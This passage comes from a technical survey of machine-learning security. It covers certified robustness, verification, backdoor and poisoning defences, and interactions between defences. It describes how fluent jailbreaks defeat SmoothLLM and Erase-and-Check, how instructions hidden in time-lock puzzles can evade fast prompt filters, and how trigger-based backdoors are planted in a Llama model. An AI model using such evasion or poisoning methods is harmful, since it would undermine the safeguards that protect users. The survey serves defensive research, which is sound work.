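$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

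In the example, this is 90% at $d = 0$, about 75% at $d = 0.3$ and 50% at $d = 0.64$, where the majority disappears. Real classifiers are usually less fragile than this worst case. But Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. (Earlier proofs, some of which used differential privacy, gave smaller radii for the same noise.)

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The certificate therefore has a small probability of being wrong, which the evaluator chooses. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 at $\sigma = 0.5$. With 1,000 copies, the radius is only about 1.2. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025)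 reports that tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per input are typical. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a newer variant that is almost ten times faster.

More noise can give a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. These are the results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
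|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which the proof covers the whole radius. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst permitted attack, whereas robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound.

Developers can avoid the sampling by building a network whose output never changes by more than the distance the input has moved. They can then calculate a safe radius from the gap between the network's top two scores. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters. At radius 1 on ImageNet, its largest network had 41.0% accuracy without an attack and 22.4% certified accuracy. Both figures are lower than smoothing achieved in 2019, but this certificate carries no risk of sampling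 error.

### Exact verification

Both methods may fail to certify a safe input. An exact verifier, if it finishes, either proves that no permitted change alters the label or finds one that does. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Tools for large networks are therefore usually inexact.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the current state of these tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One set of problems comes from networks that developers had specially trained to be provably robust. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The table shows four of the six networks, with the limit on each pixel value given on the scale of 0 to 255:

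| Task and network | Limit | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Accuracy under the worst attack is at least the certified accuracy and at most the certified accuracy plus the share of unresolved images, which it would reach if all of those images were safe. At limit 2, this range is 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide CIFAR-10 network and 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard one. Because the ranges overlap, the wide network may be more robust even though the standard one has the higher certified accuracy.

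At limit 8, the certified accuracy of 35.49% is less than half the 73.71% that RobustBench's best model scores under attack. These are different networks, so the gap doesn't measure how much AutoAttack misses. Much of the gap comes from training for provability, since the certified network labels only 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 94% for the RobustBench model.

The competition also includes larger and more modern designs, in easier forms. Its vision transformers, which use the architecture behind most language models, have only two or three layers, and the attacker may change each pixel value by 1. One network has 138 million parameters, but in some of its problems the attacker may change only one pixel.

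A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and one such result from the winner. Many verifiers also model networks with exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so a borderline input can get one label in the proof and another in practice.

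### A certificate against poisoning

None of these proofs covers attacks that corrupt the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) offers a certificate against such attacks. The method divides the training data into separate groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on each example's content, then trains one classifier on each group and combines their predictions by vote.

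An added or removed training example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by two, because the winner may lose a vote that the runner-up gains. If the top label has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up $n_B$, the answer can't change as long as the number of added or removed examples, $r$, satisfies

$$2r < n_A - n_B.$$

Suppose 50 classifiers vote on an image, with 31 for "dog" and 12 for "cat". The lead is 19, so an attacker who adds up to nine examples can't change the result, whatever those examples contain. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, so an attacker who alters up to four examples can't change the result either.

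The drawback is that each classifier learns from only a fiftieth of the data. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they could do so against only nine. The certificate also covers images carrying a backdoor trigger, so nine planted examples can't change the result of the classifiers' vote on such an image. But the trigger might still cause a misclassification without any planted examples, as an evasion attack.

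### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users may expect too much of these guarantees. A certificate gives the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different label, but doesn't establish that the input's own label is right. For example, a program that gave every image the same label would receive a certificate for all of them, including the ones it mislabelled.

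In a test, the evaluator knows the correct labels and counts only correct answers. A company using the model on a stranger's picture doesn't know the right label, and an attacker may already have altered the picture. If the altered version lies well inside the region for the wrong label, it can also receive a certificate. Cullen and colleagues also point out that attackers who can see certificates can use them to rule out places to search. They recommend letting only trusted users see them.

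These are good reasons not to treat a certificate as an alarm for detecting attacks. Certified accuracy is still a valid measure in an evaluation with known labels, but it covers only the chosen set of changes. Rotating a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixel values by large amounts, which puts the rotated image outside a small radius even though it looks almost the same to a person.

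### Certificates for language

With text, choosing the set is difficult because nobody has formally defined which rewordings keep the meaning of a request. Testing every string instead is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens. Yet *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every permitted input.

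The competition's safeNLP benchmark approximates meaning with numbers. Its developers generated variations of each sentence, turned each variation into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing them all. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The box may contain points that correspond to no sentence, and a rewording that the developers didn't generate may fall outside it. According to the developers, researchers in this area had not agreed on a common benchmark.

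Other certificates count changed tokens. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* [sic]. The system hides most of the user's prompt at random, asks the model whether to refuse what remains, and repeats this many times before taking a majority vote. If it keeps $k$ of $N$ tokens and an attacker has changed $r$ of them, a sample contains no changed token with probability

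$$P_0 = \binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

Changed tokens can affect only the remaining share of samples, $1 - P_0$. So if a proportion $p_A$ of samples originally favoured refusal, refusal keeps its majority when $p_A - (1 - P_0) > \tfrac{1}{2}$. Suppose the system keeps 5 of 20 tokens in each sample and 95% of samples favour refusal. With two changed tokens, $P_0$ is about 0.55, which is just enough to guarantee a majority, but with three it falls to about 0.40, which is too low.

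The paper states a much weaker condition, $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2P_0$, where $p_B$ is the share of samples favouring the other answer. In the same example, this would certify eight changed tokens, although about 95% of the samples would then contain at least one of them. That condition doesn't support a guarantee for an arbitrary model. Cheng and colleagues also report that their defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result is useful, but it doesn't depend on the certificate. Even a correct certificate of this kind would cover only a few substitutions, and a user who retells the request as a story changes nearly every word.

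Older certificates for chatbots make assumptions about the attack. A defence called SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak stops working once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attacks instead become gradually less successful as more characters change, and proposed a certificate based on probabilities. Another defence, Erase-and-Check, deletes progressively more text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on each version. If the attacker has only added a short string to the end of a harmful request, one version will be the original request, so the filter is as likely to catch it as it would be without the attack.

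In the tests by Pratap and colleagues, the fluent jailbreaks had no such string to delete, and their success rate stayed the same however much text Erase-and-Check removed. SmoothLLM's random changes made some attacks more successful. Both results are consistent with the proofs, because the attacks violated the proofs' assumptions. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to a general class of defences that vote over altered prompts.

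Researchers have only begun to apply exact methods to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It certifies properties of the attention mechanism, which controls how words influence one another, in the first two layers, but this falls far short of proving what the whole model will write.

### Filters that cannot work

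Some security guarantees may be impossible. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The filters they studied had no access to the model's internals.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that take a long computation to open. A harmful instruction hidden in such a puzzle looks like part of an ordinary prompt. The model runs long enough to open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter has to decide before it could open the puzzle itself. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result also holds for filters that run longer than the model, as long as their running time is polynomial. Both results assume that the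 underlying cryptography is secure.

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that see the model's answer. They construct a model and a definition of harm together, such that no efficient filter can separate harmful answers from safe ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates this result in more general terms. The theorem doesn't apply where harm is easy to recognise, and Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build in those cases. They are concerned with harm that is harder to recognise, such as a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

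They concede that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. This is a good reason to take the theorems seriously as warnings, but the proofs don't show that any chatbot now in use has such prompts, or how common such models might be. The proofs do rule out a universal guarantee for fast external filters, so a developer who wants to certify such a filter has to prove something about the particular model behind it.

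## How a defence against one attack changes exposure to others

A certificate against evasion does not cover privacy, so a certified model may still reveal whether a particular patient's record was in its training data. The defence may have made this more likely, since many defences change how a model learns. A defence against one attack sometimes also makes another harder, even though it was not designed to.

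Duddu and colleagues surveyed published findings on seven defences and eight risks and proposed a common explanation. They conjecture that a defence affects how much a model overfits or memorises its training data, and that this changes how well other attacks work.

### Overfitting and memorisation

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. The usual measure is the generalisation error, the expected loss on test data minus the expected loss on training data:

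$$G = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{test}}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{tr}}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

In practice, Duddu and colleagues use the gap between training and test accuracy, which is five percentage points for a model with 100% accuracy on its training data and 95% on test data.

Memorisation concerns a single record. Let $R$ be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$ be one record in the training set $D$. Then

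$$\text{mem}(z_i) = \Pr_{f \leftarrow R(D)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big] - \Pr_{f \leftarrow R(D \setminus z_i)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

The first term is the chance that a model trained with the record labels it correctly, and the second is the same chance for a model trained without it. Suppose the record is a picture of a hairless cat. If models label it correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.75. An ordinary tabby might score close to zero, because a model can learn to label it from the other cats in the training set.

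Overfitting and memorisation can occur separately, as Duddu and colleagues show with small artificial datasets. When they moved some test points across the boundary between two classes, the model overfitted without memorising anything. When they crowded the training points near the boundary but kept the test points well apart, it memorised without overfitting. Large models trained on real data usually do both.

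They list ten factors that influence the two quantities. Four concern the data: the number of training records, the length of the "tail" (classes with few examples), the number of input attributes, and how far the model relies on stable attributes, which remain informative when the data change. Five concern training: the smoothness of the loss, the distance between the training records and the decision boundary, and three measures of how much outputs differ (between datasets, between groups of people, and between models). The tenth is the model's capacity, meaning its number of parameters.

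### From adversarial training to membership inference

The best-studied unintended interaction is the effect of adversarial training on membership inference. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) attributes this effect to training on altered versions of each image, which makes each image influence the network's behaviour over a larger region. But the network is trained to handle alterations only of the training images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered test images.

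An attacker can use that gap directly. They alter an image, show it to the network, and guess that it was in the training data if the network still labels it correctly. If half the candidate images are training images, the guess is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy on training images} - \text{accuracy on test images}}{2}.$$

An attacker can guess that an image was in the training set if the network labels an altered version of it correctly. This guess is right about 75% of the time for the defended network. For an undefended network, which labels almost no altered images correctly, it is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Using unaltered images raises the undefended network's figure to 52.5%, because it labels 100% of training images and 95% of test images correctly.

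Song and colleagues used a slightly better attack, which guesses from the network's confidence in the correct label. It was right 57.4% of the time against the undefended network and 75.7% against the defended one. They chose the confidence threshold that worked best in each case. A real attacker would have to estimate the threshold, so might do a little worse.

They also tested the proposed cause, that the defended network memorises more. They left ten images at a time out of the training set, retrained the network, and measured how much its confidence on those images changed, covering 60 images in all. The changes were larger for the defended network, as expected if the explanation is right. The attack also became more accurate as the defence became stronger. When networks were trained to withstand changes of up to 2, 4 and 8 per pixel value, a confidence attack on unaltered images was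 right 64.5%, 69.4% and 74.9% of the time.

Duddu and colleagues turn such findings into a method of prediction. The user looks for factors that matter to both the defence and the attack, and checks whether they point the same way. Their lists give six shared factors for this pair:

| Factor | Adversarial training is more effective with, or produces | Membership inference is easier with | Predicted risk |
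|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | More | Fewer | Lower |
| Tail of rare classes | Shorter | Longer | Lower |
| Reliance on stable attributes | More | Less | Lower |
| Difference between outputs on training records and others | Larger | Larger | Higher |
| Distance from records to boundary | Larger | Smaller | Lower |
| Capacity | Larger | Larger | Higher |

Four of the six factors predict the wrong answer, but Duddu and colleagues tell the user to apply expert knowledge and give priority to the factor the attack exploits, rather than follow the majority. For most inference attacks, that factor is the difference in outputs. This gives the right answer here, but only if the user already understands the attack well. The lists are more useful for organising known results than for predicting new ones.

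Song and colleagues found an exception on Fashion MNIST, where training networks to be provably robust made membership inference harder. The attack was right 50–53% of the time, compared with 57% for an undefended network. Limited overfitting helps explain this result, because the robust networks fitted even their training data poorly, with accuracy below 90%, and so behaved similarly on training and test images.

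To test this explanation, the researchers trained a provably robust network on only a fifth of CIFAR-10, which is easier to fit. The attack was right 71.5% of the time without the defence, 78.5% when the network trained against changes of up to 0.75 per pixel value, and about 73% at 1.5, where the network no longer fitted its training data as well. An evaluator who tested only one strength could have found a large increase in risk or hardly any, depending on which they chose.

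### Two predictions and what remains unexplained

Duddu and colleagues listed 14 pairs of defence and risk that nobody had explored, made predictions for two of them, and tested those predictions on census records. They chose these pairs because they already had convenient code for the attacks and defences.

Duddu and colleagues first predicted that a defence against discrimination would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from a model's outputs. The defence trains the model until a second model can't tell a person's race or sex from the first model's predictions. This reduces the differences between groups' outputs, which reconstruction attacks exploit. With ten attributes per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, while the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 or 30 attributes, the defence made no real difference. They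 had expected this, because a record with many attributes is hard to reconstruct anyway.

Duddu and colleagues' second prediction was that explanations, which are scores showing how much each attribute contributed to a model's output, would help an attacker infer a general property of the training data, such as the share of women. In one test, the attacker had to tell whether a model was trained on data with 50% or 10% women. Using explanations from a model with about 5,800 parameters, the attacker was right 48–53% of the time, depending on the explanation method. With about 733,000 parameters, this rose to 70–74%, which fits the prediction that larger models reveal more.

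But the comparison was with random guessing, and an attacker who saw only the model's predictions might also have done better than 50%. The experiment therefore shows that explanations contain information about the training data, but not how much risk they add.

Some pairs of defence and attack share too few factors for the framework of Duddu and colleagues to make a confident prediction. These include the effect of adversarial training on poisoning and model extraction, and the effect of differential privacy on poisoning. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework suggests correlation rather than causation, and that overfitting and memorisation may not be the only causes of these interactions. The framework also considers one defence at a time, and *Landseer* (2026) notes that it offers no insight into conflicts between defences.

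### A library for testing interactions

Two of the same researchers helped develop software for measuring what the framework can't predict. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a library of attacks, defences and measures covering the same eight risks. They compared 11 earlier libraries on whether each covered security, privacy and fairness, had a consistent interface, was easy to extend, and could test unintended interactions. None could test these interactions, and at best a user could test a defence against the attack it was designed to stop.

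Most earlier libraries specialise. Waheed and colleagues consider the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox the most comprehensive for security and ML-Doctor the most comprehensive for privacy. ML-Doctor covers model extraction, membership inference, attribute inference and training data reconstruction, and its developers used it to study how overfitting and data complexity affect these risks. An evaluator could combine two libraries by hand, but their different designs make the results hard to compare.

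Amulet covers a broad range of attacks and defences, but with some loss of depth. Its only evasion attack is the standard gradient search, so it can't substitute for testing against adaptive attacks.

### Private training against a backdoor

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step of ordinary training, the computer takes a small batch of records and calculates a gradient for each, which shows how to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on that record. It then moves the parameters in the average direction. DP-SGD shortens any gradient longer than a set length $C$, which limits how far one record can move the parameters, and adds random noise to hide the record's remaining effect.

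DP-SGD gives the same guarantee as the one for support vector machines, loosened by a very small allowance, $\eta$. Researchers call the guarantee's level, $\beta$, the privacy budget. Developers use DP-SGD mainly against membership inference and data reconstruction. Limiting the influence of each training record might also hinder poisoning, because poisoned records are training records too.

Waheed and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, which they adapted to classify sentences as positive or negative. The attacker inserted a trigger into some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave each the label that the trigger was meant to produce. The table shows how often the trigger then worked on test sentences, averaged over five runs:

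| Poisoned records | No defence | Private training, budget 8 | Private training, budget 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training with a privacy budget of 1 cut the attack success rate by about 97 percentage points when 67 records were poisoned, but had almost no effect when 3,367 were. Private training also lowered ordinary accuracy from a baseline of 95.8%, by up to 2.0 points at a budget of 8 and up to 7.6 points at a budget of 1.

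The researchers also tested ONION, a defence designed for this kind of backdoor, which deletes words that a language model identifies as out of place. ONION kept the attack success rate at 7–8% however many records the attacker poisoned, and it removed the trigger from every test sentence that contained one. An evaluator would therefore have judged private training better than ONION at stopping backdoors if they had tested with only 67 poisoned records, but useless if they had tested with 3,367.

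However, the trigger was easy for ONION to detect because it was a meaningless string. A trigger made of ordinary words might look natural enough to go undetected.

### Why the protection weakens

The privacy guarantee applies to a change in one record. To see what it implies for $k$ records, start with a clean training set $D_0$ and change one record at a time until all $k$ are poisoned, giving $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_k$. Each step can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\beta}$. Leaving out $\eta$, the whole sequence gives, for any set $O$ of possible models,

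$$\Pr(R(D_k) \in O) \le e^{k\beta} \Pr(R(D_0) \in O).$$

At budget 1, one poisoned record can make a particular outcome up to 2.7 times as likely. Three records can make it 20 times as likely, and six can make it about 400 times as likely. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) uses a sequence of this kind to prove a limit on what a poisoner can achieve. It measures the attack by a cost, which is lower the closer the attacker comes to their goal. To reduce that cost by a factor of $\tau$, the attacker must change at least

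$$k \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\beta}$$

records. For a hundredfold reduction, this is five records at budget 1 and just one at budget 8.

Waheed and colleagues' results follow this pattern in direction, as they say, but not in size. For 67 records at budget 1, the limit is a factor of $e^{67}$, or about $10^{29}$, which rules out nothing of practical interest. Yet private training almost completely suppressed the backdoor. The guarantee covers the worst case, and this attack was far from it.

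If $k$ poisoned records all push the parameters in the same direction during a training step, their combined push can be as large as $kC$, while the amount of noise stays the same. The 3,367 records can therefore push about 50 times as hard as the 67. Somewhere between 67 and 3,367 records, the push becomes strong enough for the model to learn the backdoor despite the noise. The formula doesn't give that point, so the evaluator has to find it by experiment.

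Earlier experiments with smaller models gave conflicting results on whether private training protects against poisoning. Waheed and colleagues cite one study that found private models more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones, and another that attributed the benefit entirely to shortening the gradients and used privacy budgets too large to give a meaningful guarantee. A table with a single entry for "private training against poisoning" would hide these differences.

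### Mixed results for adversarial training

Waheed and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training affects attribute inference, in which an attacker works out a hidden characteristic, such as a person's race, from the model's outputs. Before interpreting each result, they decided they would normally treat a change as insignificant if it was less than five percentage points or within one standard error.

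On census data, the attack's accuracy for race rose from 58.6% to 60.6% at the strongest level of adversarial training, and for sex from 65.1% to 67.4%. Both changes fell below the threshold. On LFW, a collection of face photographs, accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one level but was only 67.8% at the next. Accuracy for sex fell slightly. The only increase above five points came from a model that classified just 33% of faces correctly under attack, so the defence had hardly worked. That 5.6-point increase is also weak evidence because the two averages had standard errors of 4.1 and 2.8 points. Waheed and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the interaction exists.

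A fixed threshold is a sensible guard against reading too much into noise, but five points is a bigger change on some measures than on others. In another of their experiments, a membership inference attack correctly identified 2.7% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of records outside the training set. If a defence raised the first figure to 7%, the attacker would identify more than twice as many training records, but the increase would still fall below the five-point threshold.

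The results for model extraction were less clear than the researchers suggest. They report that stronger adversarial training often made the stolen copy agree with the original more often, and infer that it may make models easier to steal. But that experiment includes no copy of an undefended model. A separate experiment in the same paper, on removing outliers, does have one for each dataset. Putting the two together gives these figures for the copy's fidelity:

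| Dataset | No defence | Weakest adversarial training | Strongest adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Census | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| LFW | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% |

This comparison is rough because the undefended models in the two experiments differed somewhat in accuracy. But weak adversarial training gave lower fidelity than no defence on all four datasets, and strong adversarial training gave clearly higher fidelity on only two. On LFW, the strongest training also cut the original model's accuracy from 83% to 66%. A model that gives most faces the same label would be very easy to copy, but the copy would be of little use to an attacker.

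Removing outliers, a defence against poisoning, had little effect on extraction. Discarding 40% of the CIFAR-10 training data lowered the model's accuracy from 83.7% to 70.5%, but lowered the extracted copy's fidelity only from 86.5% to 83.6%.

### The same defence on different language models

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for unintended interactions in language models on a larger scale. They applied six defences to three models and added 14 defended models that other researchers had released. They compared each defended model with its undefended version on measures of safety, fairness and privacy, leaving out the risk that the defence was meant to reduce. Excluding cases where the risk was close to zero left 166 comparisons. The defence made a statistically significant difference in 128 of them (77%), increasing the risk in 83 and reducing it in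 45.

Whether a defence made another risk better or worse often depended on the model. One method of training against harmful answers made a one-billion-parameter Llama model 28% worse at matching people's judgements about privacy, but made an eight-billion-parameter version 9% better.

The measured effect of a defence could also depend on the test. Another safety defence made the smaller Llama model answer 31% fewer direct requests for private information. But Meng and colleagues' success rate in extracting real email addresses from the model's training data rose by 13%. A privacy test made up only of direct requests would have missed the increase.

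Any further training might change a model's behaviour, so the researchers took four cases in which a defence had increased another risk. Instead of applying the defence, they trained the same base models on mathematics problems for the same number of steps. In two of the cases, the risk fell, and in the other two it rose less than it had with the defence. This suggests that the defences themselves caused at least part of the increase.

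The researchers then tested a possible cause. In one case, a privacy defence had raised the share of harmful requests that a model didn't refuse from 37% to 50%. They identified 83 artificial neurons that appeared to affect the two risks in opposite directions, and repeated the training with those neurons' parameters frozen. This time the share rose only to 42%. This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show whether overfitting or memorisation was involved.

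Each comparison behind the 77% figure ran the same trained models five times, varying only the random choices a model makes when writing its answers. A significant result therefore shows that one particular defended model differs from its base model, but training the same defence again might produce a different change.

### Models trained for experiments and models in public use

Researchers usually test attacks on models they have trained themselves, often small ones with little tuning. In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) checked whether such results also hold for public models. They collected 910 image classifiers, of which 245 came from research on security and privacy. The other 665, which they call benchmark models, mostly came from developers trying to maximise accuracy. The security models were generally less accurate.

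In model extraction, this difference reversed the correlation between the accuracy of the original model and that of the stolen copy. The correlation was −0.69 among benchmark models for CIFAR-10 and +0.998 among the less accurate security models. Many of the security models were easy to copy closely, so a more accurate original gave a more accurate copy.

Membership inference barely worked on the benchmark models for CIFAR-10, although earlier papers had reported much greater success on the same dataset. Waheed and colleagues had similarly little success with a well-trained model of celebrity faces, so they deliberately overfitted a model to test the attack. Weak training can also hide a risk, since some of the less accurate security models were harder to attack than benchmark models that overfitted by the same amount.

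Across the CIFAR-10 benchmark models, the correlation between overfitting and the success of membership inference was only 0.20, so overfitting accounted for about 4% of the variation in success. This is a problem for any explanation based mainly on overfitting, though the correlation may be weak partly because these models all overfitted fairly little.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of the security models to limited tuning. But most of these models came from research on evasion, and adversarial training also lowers accuracy, so the defence may cause some of the difference.

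Defences can behave differently on public models too. Neural Cleanse, a program that looks for backdoors, raised a false alarm on 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 benchmark models, while two other detectors raised none. Zhang and colleagues assumed the public models were clean and inspected the supposed triggers to confirm that the alarms were false.

They recommend testing new attacks and defences on at least a few public models. This is easy for an attack, which needs only a finished model. But measuring an unintended interaction requires two versions of the model that differ only in the defence. Public models seldom come in such pairs, so the evaluator usually has to train both.

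The number of training runs needed to test how defences affect other risks grows quickly. Amulet's test of private training against one backdoor used four numbers of poisoned records, three training methods (two privacy budgets and no defence) and five repetitions, or 60 training runs. Repeating it for every combination of three models and three datasets would take 540 runs. If each of the 56 pairs of defence and risk in the survey by Duddu and colleagues needed 540 runs, the total would be 30,240.

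## What happens when defences are combined

A model in real use may need several defences at once. A hospital, for example, might want an image classifier that protects its patients' privacy, resists evasion and carries a hidden mark that would prove theft. Defences that work well alone can conflict when a developer combines them, making one less effective or the model less useful.

One defence can undo a change that another made to the model. For example, a developer might plant a backdoor as a mark of ownership, then erase it by running a program that removes backdoors. Two defences can also compete for the model's limited capacity. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2022) gives the example of a private training method that works best with a very small classifier. The small classifier has no room for a hidden mark, and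 using a larger one would lose the method's advantage. A defence can also alter the inputs that another relies on, for instance by rewriting a user's prompt before it reaches a filter.

### Proving ownership of a protected model

Szyller and Asokan tested three ways of proving ownership. For a watermark, the owner also trains the model on 100 unrelated images with arbitrary labels, and a suspect model that gives the same labels is probably a copy. For radioactive data, the owner slightly alters 10% of the training images. A model trained on them has a lower loss on the altered images than on the originals, which reveals that someone used the dataset. Dataset inference checks whether a suspect model responds differently to the owner's training images than to other images, and it requires no changes to the data or the model.

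The researchers combined each method with private training (DP-SGD with a privacy budget of 3) and with adversarial training. They trained more than 1,000 models, including ten for each pair on each dataset. They called a pair conflicting if ordinary or robust accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points compared with using one defence alone, or if watermark accuracy fell by more than 30. Radioactive data needed a loss difference of at least 0.01. These are the results before and after adding the second defence:

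| Combination | Measure | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Watermark and private training | Watermark accuracy | 97% → 36% | 99% → 30% | 97% → 12% |
| Radioactive data and private training | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.091 | 0.191 → 0.110 | 0.202 → 0.190 |
| Watermark and adversarial training | Watermark accuracy | 97% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 97% → 97% |
| Watermark and adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 95% → 88% | 69% → 51% | 82% → 65% |
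| Radioactive data and adversarial training | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 |

A watermark works only if the model memorises 100 unusual images, which private training makes difficult. Radioactive data still worked with private training because it uses many altered images that push the model in the same direction. However, radioactive data failed with adversarial training, which replaces every training image with an altered version.

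The watermark survived adversarial training, but robust accuracy fell. Szyller and Asokan hadn't expected the drop, since the watermark images look nothing like the rest of the training data. They suspect that the images' arbitrary labels make it easier for an evasion attack to cause a wrong prediction.

The CIFAR-10 network had 82% robust accuracy against changes of up to 10 per pixel value, which is higher than RobustBench's best model achieves at the smaller limit of 8. The attack in this experiment was therefore probably weak, and a stronger one might change the sizes of these drops.

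The 30-point threshold for watermarks is also stricter than an owner may need. An unrelated model that picks one of ten labels at random would match the watermark on at least $k$ of the 100 images with probability

$$\sum_{i=k}^{100} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.1^{i}\, 0.9^{100-i}.$$

The probability of getting at least 36 matches by chance on MNIST is about three in a trillion, so the owner could still recognise an exact copy. On CIFAR-10 there were only 12 matches, which would happen by chance about 30% of the time, so the watermark can't show that a model was copied.

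Szyller and Asokan tried weakening one defence to save the other, but found no setting that kept both effective. They then applied private training only to the main data and trained on the watermark images in the ordinary way. Watermark accuracy returned to 97% on MNIST and 99% on Fashion MNIST, and reached 67% on CIFAR-10. Training on the watermark images adds no noise, so those steps fall outside the usual privacy guarantee, though the images may contain nothing private. The same separation did little to resolve either conflict with adversarial training.

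Dataset inference did not conflict with either defence. But it sometimes identified a model as stolen when someone had trained the model independently on similar data, so an owner who relied on this method could accuse an innocent developer.

### Predicting conflicts without training

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, wanted to avoid training so many models. They developed a procedure called Def\Con that predicts whether two defences will conflict from a description of how each one works. The user takes the defences in the order in which they will be applied:

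1. Check whether both act at the same stage. The stages are before training, when a defence changes the data, during training, and after training, when it changes the finished model, its inputs or its outputs.
2. If the stage is the same, check whether the second defence changes the whole model or all the training data. If it does, predict a conflict, because it will overwrite the first. Otherwise predict that the two are compatible.
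3. If the stages differ, check whether the first defence makes use of a weakness that the second removes, even as a side effect. If so, predict a conflict. Otherwise predict that they are compatible.

For example, a developer might put a backdoor watermark in the training data and later prune the model, deleting the parts that respond to backdoors. These defences act at different stages, but pruning removes the weakness the watermark relies on, so Def\Con predicts a conflict.

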